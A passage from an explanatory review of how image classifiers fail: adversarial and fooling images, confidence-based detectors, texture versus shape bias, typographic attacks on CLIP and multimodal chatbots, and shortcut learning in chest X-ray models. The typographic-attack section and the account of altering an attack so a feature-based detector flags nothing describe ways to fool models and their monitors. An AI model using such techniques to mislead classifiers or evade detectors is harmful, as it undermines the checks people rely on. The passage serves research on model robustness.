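2. Sample the category. Start from random static, adjust the pixel values in the direction that raises the "cat" score, and stop once the confidence passes 90%. Repeat this from many random starts.
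3. Measure in how many directions the samples vary.

In the strict sense the category has all 3,072 dimensions, because a small enough change in any direction leaves an image inside it. The third step therefore uses an effective dimension called the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along independent directions, it is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Three directions with variances of 4, 1 and 1 have a participation ratio of 36/18 = 2, while three with equal variances have a ratio of 3. For an ordinary network, the categories had a participation ratio of about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real photographs of the same classes. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs.

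A toy model shows why this matters. Suppose a category is a d-dimensional ellipsoid (a stretched ball) placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to the category is then approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is a kind of average radius. The second term is zero if the category is wide enough. The first term comes from the D − d directions in which the category has no width at all. In each of these a random image misses it, and the average squared miss is 1/6, the same as for two random numbers between 0 and 1.

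With D = 3,072, a category of 20 dimensions lies at a squared distance of about 509 from a random image, almost as far away as another random image (512). With 3,060 dimensions, the first term is only 12/6 = 2. Changing every value by the usual limit of 8/255 moves an image by a squared distance of about 3. So if a category is wide and nearly full-dimensional, a change this small can move almost any image into it, including photographs of other things. Salvatore and colleagues propose this geometric explanation of adversarial examples.

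In tests on 18 networks with different levels of robust accuracy, the more robust networks had categories with fewer dimensions, as predicted, and those categories lay farther from random images. The squared distance rose from near zero to about 600. The most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250. In the model that led RobustBench in about 2024, samples from the deer, dog and horse categories, which had ratios of 80 to 140, looked like those animals. Samples from nearly all other categories and networks looked like noise.

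The dimension and the distance are not independent measurements, however, because the sampling program starts from static and stops as soon as the network's confidence passes the 90% threshold. If a slight change is enough, the samples are still almost pure static, which varies in nearly every direction. Robust accuracy is measured separately, so its link with dimension is better evidence. But the threshold may distort that comparison, because robust networks typically assign only 60% to 70% confidence to photographs they classify correctly.

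In an earlier study, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022), Fort, Cubuk and colleagues found the opposite trend. They cut random flat slices through the space of images and searched each slice for an image that the network would accept as a member of a given category. The fewer dimensions a slice needs to contain such an image, the more dimensions the category must have. They also found more than 3,000 dimensions per category, but networks that were more accurate or more resistant to random noise had categories with more dimensions. The two results may be compatible, since resistance to noise differs from resistance to attack and the methods define dimension differently, but a lower dimension is not a general sign of a better network.

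The human side of the comparison is also uncertain. Salvatore and colleagues use photographs to represent everything people would accept as a cat. People would also accept sketches, cartoons and very grainy pictures, so the human category must be broader than a collection of photographs, though nobody knows by how much. But hardly anyone would accept pure static as a cat, so there is clearly a gap between the human category and the model's.

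### The same test on CLIP

The problem also affects models without a fixed list of categories. CLIP, a model trained on images paired with captions, scores how well an image matches a text, with 1 as a perfect match. Salvatore and colleagues sampled images that scored at least 0.6 for captions such as "a photo of a bedroom". The set of these images had more than 135,000 dimensions out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs. The meaningless caption "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" gave practically the same result, so the number of dimensions has little to do with what the caption means.

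This set is an unusual example of the category because ordinary photographs score only about 0.3 even with a fitting caption. With a threshold of 0.6, the set contains images that score higher for the caption than real bedrooms do. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) had already produced a single meaningless image that scored 0.54 or 0.55 for the titles of ten famous artworks, while the artworks themselves scored between 0.27 and 0.33 for their own titles. An image search that relies on CLIP would rank that image above the *Mona Lisa* for the query "Mona Lisa".

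### Photographs degraded beyond recognition

In July 2026 Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, turned the usual attack around and looked for a large change that leaves the label as it was:

f(x′) = y and ‖x′ − x‖ > ε

Here x is the photograph, y its correct label and x′ the altered image. The program repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the score for y, and whenever the altered image comes too close to the original, the program moves it back out to the distance ε. At the largest distances, CIFAR-10 photographs become coloured noise, but the ResNet18 network under attack still gave every image the original photograph's correct label, with about 100% confidence.

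Borji mostly used other models in place of people to estimate how recognisable the images still were, but also ran a pilot with five volunteers.

| Recogniser | Unaltered photographs | Most degraded images |
|---|---|---|
| Network under attack | 100% | 100% |
| Second network of a different design | 93% | 48.5% |
| Network trained on outlines only | 60% | 10.5% |
| Five volunteers | 85% | 8% |

CLIP recognised 24% of the most degraded CIFAR-10 images and 33% of similar ones from ImageNet. Networks used as stand-ins for human viewers give widely different results, and none can establish what people see. A second network may fail to recognise an image only because the alterations were specific to the first.

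The pilot is more direct but very small. Only 12 of its 260 judgements concerned the most degraded images, so the 8% represents a single correct answer, with a 95% interval from 0 to 25%. The volunteers could also choose "cannot tell", and did so in 83% of these cases, whereas the network had to pick a category. The pilot makes it very likely that these images are much harder for people than for the network, but it cannot show exactly how much harder.

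Borji chose the correct label for the program to use in building each image, so the network's perfect score is not evidence of better vision. The images are in effect fooling images that start from a photograph.

Adversarial training did not help, as a network with 45% robust accuracy kept its label on all of the images. This is compatible with the finding that robust networks have smaller categories, because Borji's attack can change an image by any amount and needs only one suitable image in the category.

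### Why confidence does not show that an input is familiar

Rejecting answers with low confidence does not always catch meaningless inputs. Borji tested two detectors based on the network's output scores, and neither flagged any of the degraded images.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that using a classifier's confidence to detect unfamiliar inputs is wrong in principle. Confidence measures how strongly the classifier favours one category over the others, not whether the input resembles the training data. If a classifier for cats and dogs has learned to look for pointed ears, it may confidently classify an aeroplane with pointed wings as a cat. It may also give low confidence to a blurry photograph of a small fluffy animal, even though it was trained on pictures like that.

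In many common networks, confidence rises with distance from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative sums and pass positive sums on unchanged. Such a network behaves like a single weighted sum far enough from the data in almost any direction, so the gaps between its raw numbers keep growing with distance. Multiplying the raw numbers in the malamute example (2.0, 1.0 and 0.1) by ten would raise the top score from 0.66 to 0.99995.

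The proof does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. But when Hein and colleagues ran a CIFAR-10 network on smoothed noise, it was 82.5% confident on average, compared with 94.9% on test photographs. They then trained a network to give equal scores to all ten categories on noise, including noise altered to raise its confidence. Its average confidence on noise fell to 10%, the lowest possible value, with no loss of accuracy on photographs, but it was still 76.4% on photographs of objects from other categories.

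Another remedy is to add a category for everything else. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a suitable extra category stops confidence from approaching 100% on inputs far from the training data. The result does not cover unfamiliar inputs closer to that data, and Li and colleagues argue that adding a category for unseen things does not solve the general problem.

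Other detectors ignore confidence and check whether the network's internal features for an image are close to those of its training images. One of these flagged all of Borji's degraded CIFAR-10 images. When he changed the attack to keep the features close too, the detector flagged none, and the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time. Such detectors can also fail without an attacker. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Given one dog and one familiar image, a feature-based detector would pick out the dog only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The network had not been trained to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped.

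Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that generative models, which learn how probable an image is as well as what it shows, would give fooling images a low probability. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested several such models on a simpler task. After training on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, the models gave pictures of house numbers a higher probability than photographs of the kind they were trained on.

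## A cat with the skin of an elephant

A cue-conflict image combines the shape of one object with the surface of another, so an observer's answer shows which cue carried more weight. The best-known example has the outline and face of a cat and the wrinkled skin of an elephant. People still see a cat. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on this image. ResNet-50 labelled it an Indian elephant with 64% confidence, and its next two guesses were a lemur and a black swan.

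### How the test works

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bottle, cat and truck. They also collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category. The texture for an animal was usually a close-up of its skin or fur, while the texture for a bottle was many bottles crowded together. They kept only pictures that all four networks they tested could recognise.

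They then combined the pictures by style transfer, in which a program adjusts the pixels of a new image until a neural network's responses to it meet two conditions. The responses at each position must match those to the object photograph, which preserves the contours. Certain overall statistics, such as which small patterns tend to occur together, must match those of the texture picture. This produced 1,280 images, five for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category. The two categories were the same in 80 images and conflicted in the other 1,200.

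Ten people took the test. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise that limits how long the brain can keep processing it. The participants then had a second and a half to click one of 16 icons. Their instructions did not mention shape or texture and stated that there was no right or wrong answer.

The result is a number called shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

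Suppose a network labels 150 of the 1,200 images with the shape category, 530 with the texture category, and the other 520 with something else. Its shape bias is 150/680, or 22%, because the calculation excludes the 520 other answers.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. When Geirhos and colleagues told ten other people to ignore the shapes and click on the texture, they still showed a substantial shape bias. The gap between people and the networks was smaller when the researchers made the images by filling an object's silhouette with a texture instead.

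### Why small patches are enough

A network can do well on ImageNet without learning what whole objects look like. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, showed this with BagNet, which classifies an image using only small patches of it. In one version, each patch is 33 pixels wide and covers about 2% of the picture. BagNet computes a raw number for every category from each patch, averages these numbers over all patches and converts the averages into scores. The averages do not depend on where the patches are, so BagNet has no information about how the parts of an object fit together.

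Even so, BagNet's five highest-scoring categories included the right one for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With patches 17 pixels wide, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. ResNet-50, which can use the whole picture, reached 92.9%.

One can also look up which patches BagNet relied on. For the tench, a large fish, they often showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers like to be photographed holding up their catch. Typewriter keys often counted as evidence for a handheld computer. Brendel and Bethge point out that for a classifier of this type, five loose wheels are better evidence of a bicycle than a normal photograph of one. (Animals with extra legs cause trouble for much newer models too.)

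BagNet shows that local cues are enough for ImageNet, but not that ordinary networks rely on them. There is more direct evidence that VGG-16 does. Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs into textures that kept the local patterns but lost the overall layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the scrambled images very hard to recognize. Deeper networks resemble BagNet less because they combine information over larger distances.

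### Training on repainted photographs

If networks use texture because it works on ImageNet, making texture useless should change what they learn. Geirhos and colleagues restyled every ImageNet photograph after a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. The texture then carried no information about the category, but the large shapes mostly remained.

Small patches were no longer enough to classify the repainted photographs reliably. A BagNet with patches 9 pixels wide had the right category in its top five for 70.0% of ordinary photographs, but for only 10.0% of repainted ones after training on them. ResNet-50 dropped less, from 92.9% to 79.0%. Training on the repainted photographs also raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. Its design had not changed, so its earlier preference for texture must have come largely from the training pictures.

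The network trained only on repainted photographs had a top-five accuracy of 82.6% on ordinary ones, ten points below the usual figure, because it had not learned textures that help with recognition. A network trained on both kinds and then on ordinary photographs alone avoided this loss. Its first answer was right for 76.7% of ordinary photographs, compared with 76.1% for the standard network.

Geirhos and colleagues also reported that shape-based networks handle noise and other distortions absent from their training better, although not blur. The variety of the training pictures may matter more here than the preference for shape. On a standard set of 15 corruptions, including fog, snow and several kinds of noise, training on both collections cut the error score from 76.7 to 69.3. But the network with the 81% shape bias, trained only on repainted pictures, scored 77.3, slightly worse than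 the standard network.

### Larger models

Very large models came to rely on shape more as people do, without being trained on repainted images. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) reported that its model matched human shape bias more closely than any earlier model. The largest previous vision transformer had 4 billion parameters.

Larger models do not reliably have a stronger shape bias, though. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) tested vision-language models on cue-conflict images. One version of InstructBLIP had a shape bias of about 68%, while GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading model for images at the time, had one of the lowest. Enlarging the language part of a model had no consistent effect. A human-like shape bias does not guarantee human-like mistakes either. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens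 and colleagues, 2026) found that no model's error consistency with people came close to that between people.

### Do these networks prefer texture at all?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the cue-conflict test favours the result it found. They raise three objections:

- The "textures" contain more than texture. A crowd of clocks also contains the outlines of clocks, as well as their colours.
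- Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole image, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. A network that adds up evidence from all positions therefore gets more evidence for the texture.
- People answered by clicking on icons that were themselves silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

Their alternative is to weaken one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy is left. They suppressed texture by smoothing surfaces with a filter that mostly preserves edges. They suppressed overall shape by cutting the picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffling the squares. A six-by-six grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear. Twenty people and a range of networks sorted the same pictures into 16 categories, and this time the people chose from written names.

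The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each observer kept.

| Observer | Overall shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when most of the texture was removed from the images, so it can hardly depend mainly on texture. Shuffling small squares of the images reduced its accuracy far more. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. CLIP's pattern of reliance on different features is very close to that of humans. Networks of the same design depended more on colour when trained on medical images, and more on texture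 when trained on aerial and satellite pictures.

Both results can be true because the two methods measure different things. The cue-conflict test measures which cue a network follows when two cues point to different categories. Suppression measures how badly a network does without one cue when the others still point to the right answer. Suppose texture adds 3 to the raw number for a category, shape adds 2, and a network needs 1.5 to get the answer right. The network then follows texture in every conflict, but it still gets the answer right when texture is removed, because shape alone is enough.

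They also distinguish texture from shape differently. Geirhos and colleagues count any pattern that repeats across an image as texture, even one made of little bottles. For Burgert and colleagues, texture is fine surface detail, and the neck of a bottle is local shape. Much of what BagNet uses would be local shape by the second definition. The squares of the six-by-six grid are only about 37 pixels wide, so nearly every 33-pixel patch of a shuffled picture would cross a cut.

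Suppression has weaknesses of its own, which Burgert and colleagues acknowledge. It weakens a cue without removing it. In their check, the smoothing filter left about half of the measured texture. Shuffling also creates artificial edges that could confuse a network regardless of the shapes it has lost. Suppressing texture reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by about 20%, but people's by only 2%. The evidence therefore still supports the claim that networks of this kind depend on texture more than people do, even if it does not support the claim that they depend mainly on texture.

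*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many cue-conflict images are hard to recognise by either cue. When ImageNet networks could choose from all their categories, they named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. Shape bias does not reflect these low rates because it is a ratio. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets a shape bias of 80%, the same as one that recognises 80% of shapes and 20% of textures.

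The ratio can also rise because a network has become worse at using texture, but no better at using shape. Adversarial training seems to be an example. Kim and colleagues measured the two cues separately and found that it had not made networks more sensitive to either, although on the old images it had appeared to increase shape bias more than methods designed for that purpose.

Their replacement test presents shape and texture in separate images. Each image scores 1 divided by the right category's position in the network's ranking, so second place earns 0.5 and hundredth place 0.01. The texture preference is the average score for textures divided by the sum of the averages for textures and shapes. For ResNet-50 it was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the old images.

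That is good evidence that ResNet-50 can use both cues when both are clear, but weaker evidence about which cue it follows when they conflict, since the new test contains no such conflicts. Kim and colleagues also chose ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape and ten they recognise mainly by texture, which makes a balanced result more likely.

### An apple labelled "iPod"

Written words can override an object's appearance in much the same way. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues put a note reading "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, and CLIP classified the picture as an iPod. This is called a typographic attack, and it requires only a pen and paper.

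CLIP had learned to read although nobody set out to teach it to. Its training images came with captions, and a word on a sign or a package is often a good clue to the caption. Some of its internal units learned to respond to a concept in any form. OpenAI, CLIP's developer, describes a unit that responds both to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$". The researchers got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank by triggering that unit. *Disentangling Visual and Written Concepts in CLIP*, a 2022 paper that *QuISE* (2026) discusses, also found that the problem arose because the part of CLIP that processes images mixes written and visual concepts.

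CLIP had at least partly recognized the apple. It can only choose among the captions it is given, and better-worded captions made the error much less common.

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested 99 CLIP-type models and about a dozen chatbots that accept images. They used 1,162 photographs of real objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The models had to choose between the object and the word, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For comparison, the researchers covered the writing with the colour of the note.

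| Model | Accuracy with the word covered | Accuracy with the word visible |
|---|---|---|
| A CLIP model from OpenAI | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA with a small language model (8 billion weights) | 98.1% | 39.5% |
| LLaVA with a larger language model (34 billion weights) | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The CLIP-type models lost 26 percentage points on average. The two LLaVA rows are the most informative, because both models receive their picture from the CLIP model in the first row. The larger one still named the object 85% of the time, so the CLIP model must pass on information about the object, and the size of the language model seems to affect whether the chatbot uses it. Training data also matters, since versions of one CLIP design scored from 68% to 92% with the word visible, depending on which image collection they were trained on.

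Some remedies work on a finished model, without retraining. *Dyslexify* (2025) locates the parts of CLIP that make it sensitive to writing and suppresses them when the model is in use. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) takes a similar approach and reports that it also helps chatbots that use such a model to process images. The risk is that a model that ignores writing becomes less useful for reading documents or road signs.

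By November 2026, large open models were choosing the pictured object over a conflicting printed word more often than people do. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, printed such a word in large letters across photographs and asked which of 16 options best described the image. Among answers that named either the object or the word, people chose the object 67.5% of the time, the smallest Qwen3.5 model 29.4% and the largest 96.5%. In the InternVL3.5 family, the figure rose from 39.5% to 95.2% as the models got larger.

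About a third of the human answers named the word, which suggests that choosing it is not always an error that only machines make. "Which option best describes the image?" is a vague question when a word covers most of the picture. More specific questions largely removed the problem for the four mid-sized models that Gavrikov and colleagues tested. The models named the object at least 96% of the time when prompted for it, and the word at least 98% of the time when prompted for the text.

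## Chest X-ray classifiers that recognised the hospital

A chest X-ray contains clues to where it was taken. Technicians place a small metal token in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side, scanners from different makers produce slightly different pictures, and hospitals process and store them differently. If one hospital has far more pneumonia than another, anything that identifies the hospital also helps to predict pneumonia.

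In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether classifiers exploit this. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels, which came mostly from software that searched radiologists' reports, put the rate of pneumonia at 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

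The table shows the AUC of their classifiers on X-rays not used in training. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
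| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |
| No images, only each hospital's pneumonia rate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.861 | 0.5 |

The model trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on their combined images, but within each hospital it did about as well as a model trained on that hospital alone. The extra performance came from ranking Mount Sinai's images above the NIH's as more likely to show pneumonia. This raised the AUC because 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 80% of those without it came from the NIH. A rule that ignores the image and ranks patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate reaches an AUC of 0.861.

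The model did no worse in Indiana than within either of its own two hospitals, so the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 mostly shows that 0.931 was inflated. The Indiana figure is a rough estimate because it rests on only 39 cases of pneumonia.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence of harm. Zech and colleagues drew samples of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two large sources, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the model scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. So concentrating the cases in one hospital made the model look much better on patients from the two hospitals and probably made it worse on patients from other hospitals.

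The researchers trained another classifier to identify where an X-ray came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of the images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. They also divided NIH images into 49 regions and found that, on average, 36 of them were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. The metal tokens were especially strong evidence, but the classifier could identify the source without them.

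This problem can occur even within a single hospital. A classifier distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 images. The researchers noticed only after looking through the images by hand that the two departments used scanners from different makers, and that one stored its images with black and white reversed. The pneumonia rates also differed, at 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

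### Shortcut learning and the two-hospital calculation

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. In the paper's simplest demonstration, a network was trained to tell stars from moons. The training pictures always had stars in the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved.

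The hospital case works the same way. Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 X-rays, and 90% of the patients at A are ill, but only 10% at B are. A model that uses only which hospital an X-ray came from labels everyone at A "ill" and everyone at B "healthy". The table shows how its accuracy changes with the rates of illness.

| Ill at A | Ill at B | Correct at A | Correct at B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
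| 90% | 10% | 900 | 900 | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 10% | 90% | 100 | 100 | 10% |

Engineers usually test a classifier on images they set aside at random before training. These images have the same link between hospital and illness as the training images, so this model also scores about 90% on them. A bigger test set would only measure that score more precisely. A model that based its predictions on the lungs and was right 85% of the time at any hospital would score lower on this test, although it would be far more useful at a third hospital.

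The hospital can determine a model's answer even if the model has learned to examine lungs. Suppose the appearance of the lungs indicates the right answer 85% of the time, for ill and healthy patients alike. Based on the hospital alone, a patient at A has odds of illness of 9 to 1. If the patient's lungs look healthy, we multiply these odds by 0.15/0.85 and get about 1.6 to 1, or a 61% chance of illness, so "ill" is still the more likely answer. The most accurate rule therefore gives every patient the usual label for their hospital, and the evidence from the lungs affects only the model's confidence.

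Scoring the model separately at each hospital can expose this shortcut. At hospital A, a model that relies only on the hospital labels every patient ill, including the healthy ones. But this check requires someone to suspect that the hospital matters, and each hospital must have supplied both ill and healthy patients.

### COVID-19 models that recognised the dataset

Early COVID-19 classifiers often failed the second condition, because their developers took the positive X-rays from one source and the negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a dataset of this kind. The positive images came from an online repository of 408 X-rays collected from scientific papers and websites. Nearly all the negative ones came from the NIH collection that Zech and colleagues had used.

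DeGrave and colleagues also built a second dataset that they expected to be safer, with all images from the region of Valencia in Spain. They trained models on each dataset and tested them on both.

| Trained on | AUC on new images from the same dataset | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed online and NIH images | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Images from the Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The first model lost about half of its advantage over guessing, and the second lost even more. The Spanish dataset still combined two repositories, one with only positive images and one with only negative ones. The X-ray beam had passed through the patient from front to back, as is common with portable machines, in 58% of the positive images but only 5% of the negative ones. Performance also dropped for simpler networks and for models tested only on positive images in which a radiologist had noted signs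 of COVID-19. The latter result makes it less likely that the drop came from patients whose lungs looked normal.

DeGrave and colleagues used three methods to find out which cues the models relied on:

- Saliency maps estimate how much each pixel contributes to the answer. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left-right markers, the corners of the image and the diaphragm.
- A pair of image generators learned to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and the reverse. The generators changed the lungs much as the disease would, but they also added or removed markers and altered the borders.
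- The researchers edited X-rays by hand and measured how the model's answer changed.

The edits are the most direct evidence. Putting the marker from a positive X-ray on a negative one raised the model's confidence in COVID-19 from about 0.0001% to 50%. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray into the top corners, where they tended to be in positive ones, raised it from about 0.001% to 0.8%. Both edits had a larger effect than almost all of 1,000 random patches of the same size. But these are single examples, and the second edit was far from changing the diagnosis. The model probably combined many such cues.

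These models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science department, that it was safe to assume their clinical use was "rare or nonexistent". Hospitals mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests.

### Equal test scores, different models

In the two-hospital example, training favours the shortcut because it scores higher than the lungs. In other cases several rules score equally well, and chance decides which one a model learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. If R(f) is the average loss of model f on such data and R′(f) its average loss in use, two models f and g can have

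R(f) ≈ R(g) but R′(f) ≠ R′(g)

To show this, they trained the same network repeatedly, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices a program makes. Fifty copies of ResNet-50 had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones.

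Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease differed more in their scores on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. In two of the copies, the relation between confidence and accuracy was almost the same for all four familiar camera types but clearly different for the new one. The test with the new camera type had only 287 images, but D'Amour and colleagues calculated that sample size was unlikely to explain the extra variation.

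A hospital that has validated a model needs to test it again whenever the developer retrains it, even on the same images, because the new copy may rely on different cues.

### Remedies and their limits

**Testing elsewhere.** Testing at an outside hospital exposes many shortcuts that a random split hides, because the link between local scanners and local illness no longer holds. But some shortcuts work everywhere. Patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest drain to treat it, and *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes the drain as a typical shortcut for this diagnosis. A model that detects drains could do well at every hospital and still miss new patients who do not have one yet. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex at outside hospitals, so part of their models' remaining performance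 may come from shortcuts.

**Balancing the data** means showing the model equal numbers of X-rays from ill and healthy patients at each hospital, so that recognising the hospital alone gives only 50% accuracy in training. In the example above, A has only 100 healthy patients and B only 100 ill ones. Balancing them requires either discarding 1,600 of the 2,000 X-rays or showing the model each of the rare ones nine times, which risks it memorising them. Balancing is impossible where one source has only positive images, as in the Spanish dataset.

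Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several methods on handwritten digits, chest X-rays and eye scans. The best ones combined balancing with a second measure, which splits the network's internal description of an image into two parts. One part has to predict the disease and the other the unwanted cue, such as the patient's sex, and the training program minimises

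classification loss + λ × statistical dependence between the two parts

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This worked better than balancing alone, at a similar computing cost. It requires a label for the unwanted cue on the training images, so it only helps against shortcuts that somebody has already identified.

Another option is masking, which blanks out everything except the lungs. This removes tokens and text, but Zech and colleagues found traces of the hospital in most regions of the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that sharpness and contrast alone could separate positive from negative images in COVIDx, a popular COVID-19 dataset, but found no such differences in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Masking doesn't remove differences in sharpness and contrast, because they affect the lungs too. *Impact of Lung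 Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes an earlier study that isolated the lungs and still found signs of dataset bias.

**Penalising the shortcut.** If people mark the irrelevant pixels, the training program can add a penalty whenever the model's output depends on them:

usual loss + λ × sum of the squared slopes of the output at the marked pixels

A slope describes only how the network responds very close to the original image, so a network can have a slope near zero there and still react strongly to a slightly larger change. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, therefore penalise the largest slope they can find within a range of changes to the marked pixels, much as adversarial training looks for the worst change to an image. Their method made 20% fewer test errors than the best earlier ones and could work with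 only a fifth of the training images marked. Their tests included a medical task, but they had added the shortcut in it themselves.

Sun, Zhuang and colleagues applied a similar idea to robots in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026). They trained robot-control models to attend to the objects that mattered for a task. This raised one model's success rate on a simulated coffee task from 58% to 85% when there were unrelated objects on the table.

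Marking pixels doesn't help if nobody knows where the shortcut is. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs no marks. During training, it hides the regions that most affect the model's answer, so the model has to learn other cues as well. This improved accuracy on several versions of ImageNet, but it would probably help less with X-rays in which almost every region identifies the hospital.

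*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, a 2026 review, describes an attempt to remove information about the source hospital from a large, finished model for tissue slides. Before the correction, a classifier could identify the hospital from the model's internal features with an AUC of 0.948. Afterwards the AUC was 0.579, close to guessing, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. According to the review, a model may also contain information about the hospital without relying on it.

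*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, October 2026) examined attention heads, the components of a vision transformer that control how much it draws on each part of an image. One head focused on text in the corner rather than the lungs in 62% of 200 chest X-rays, and further training on X-rays hardly changed this. But disabling the head in a diagnostic model changed only 5% of the diagnoses, about equally often whether or not the head had focused on the corner. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information, but the diagnoses may never have depended on the text. The head already focused on the text in a model trained only on ordinary photographs, so it may be responding to sharp contrast.

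Editing an X-ray tests more directly which features a classifier relies on. *RoentMod* (2025) automates the editing, making realistic changes to real chest X-rays. Its results suggest that models trained to detect several diseases at once may use signs of one disease as a cue for another.

### Is a shortcut stupid?

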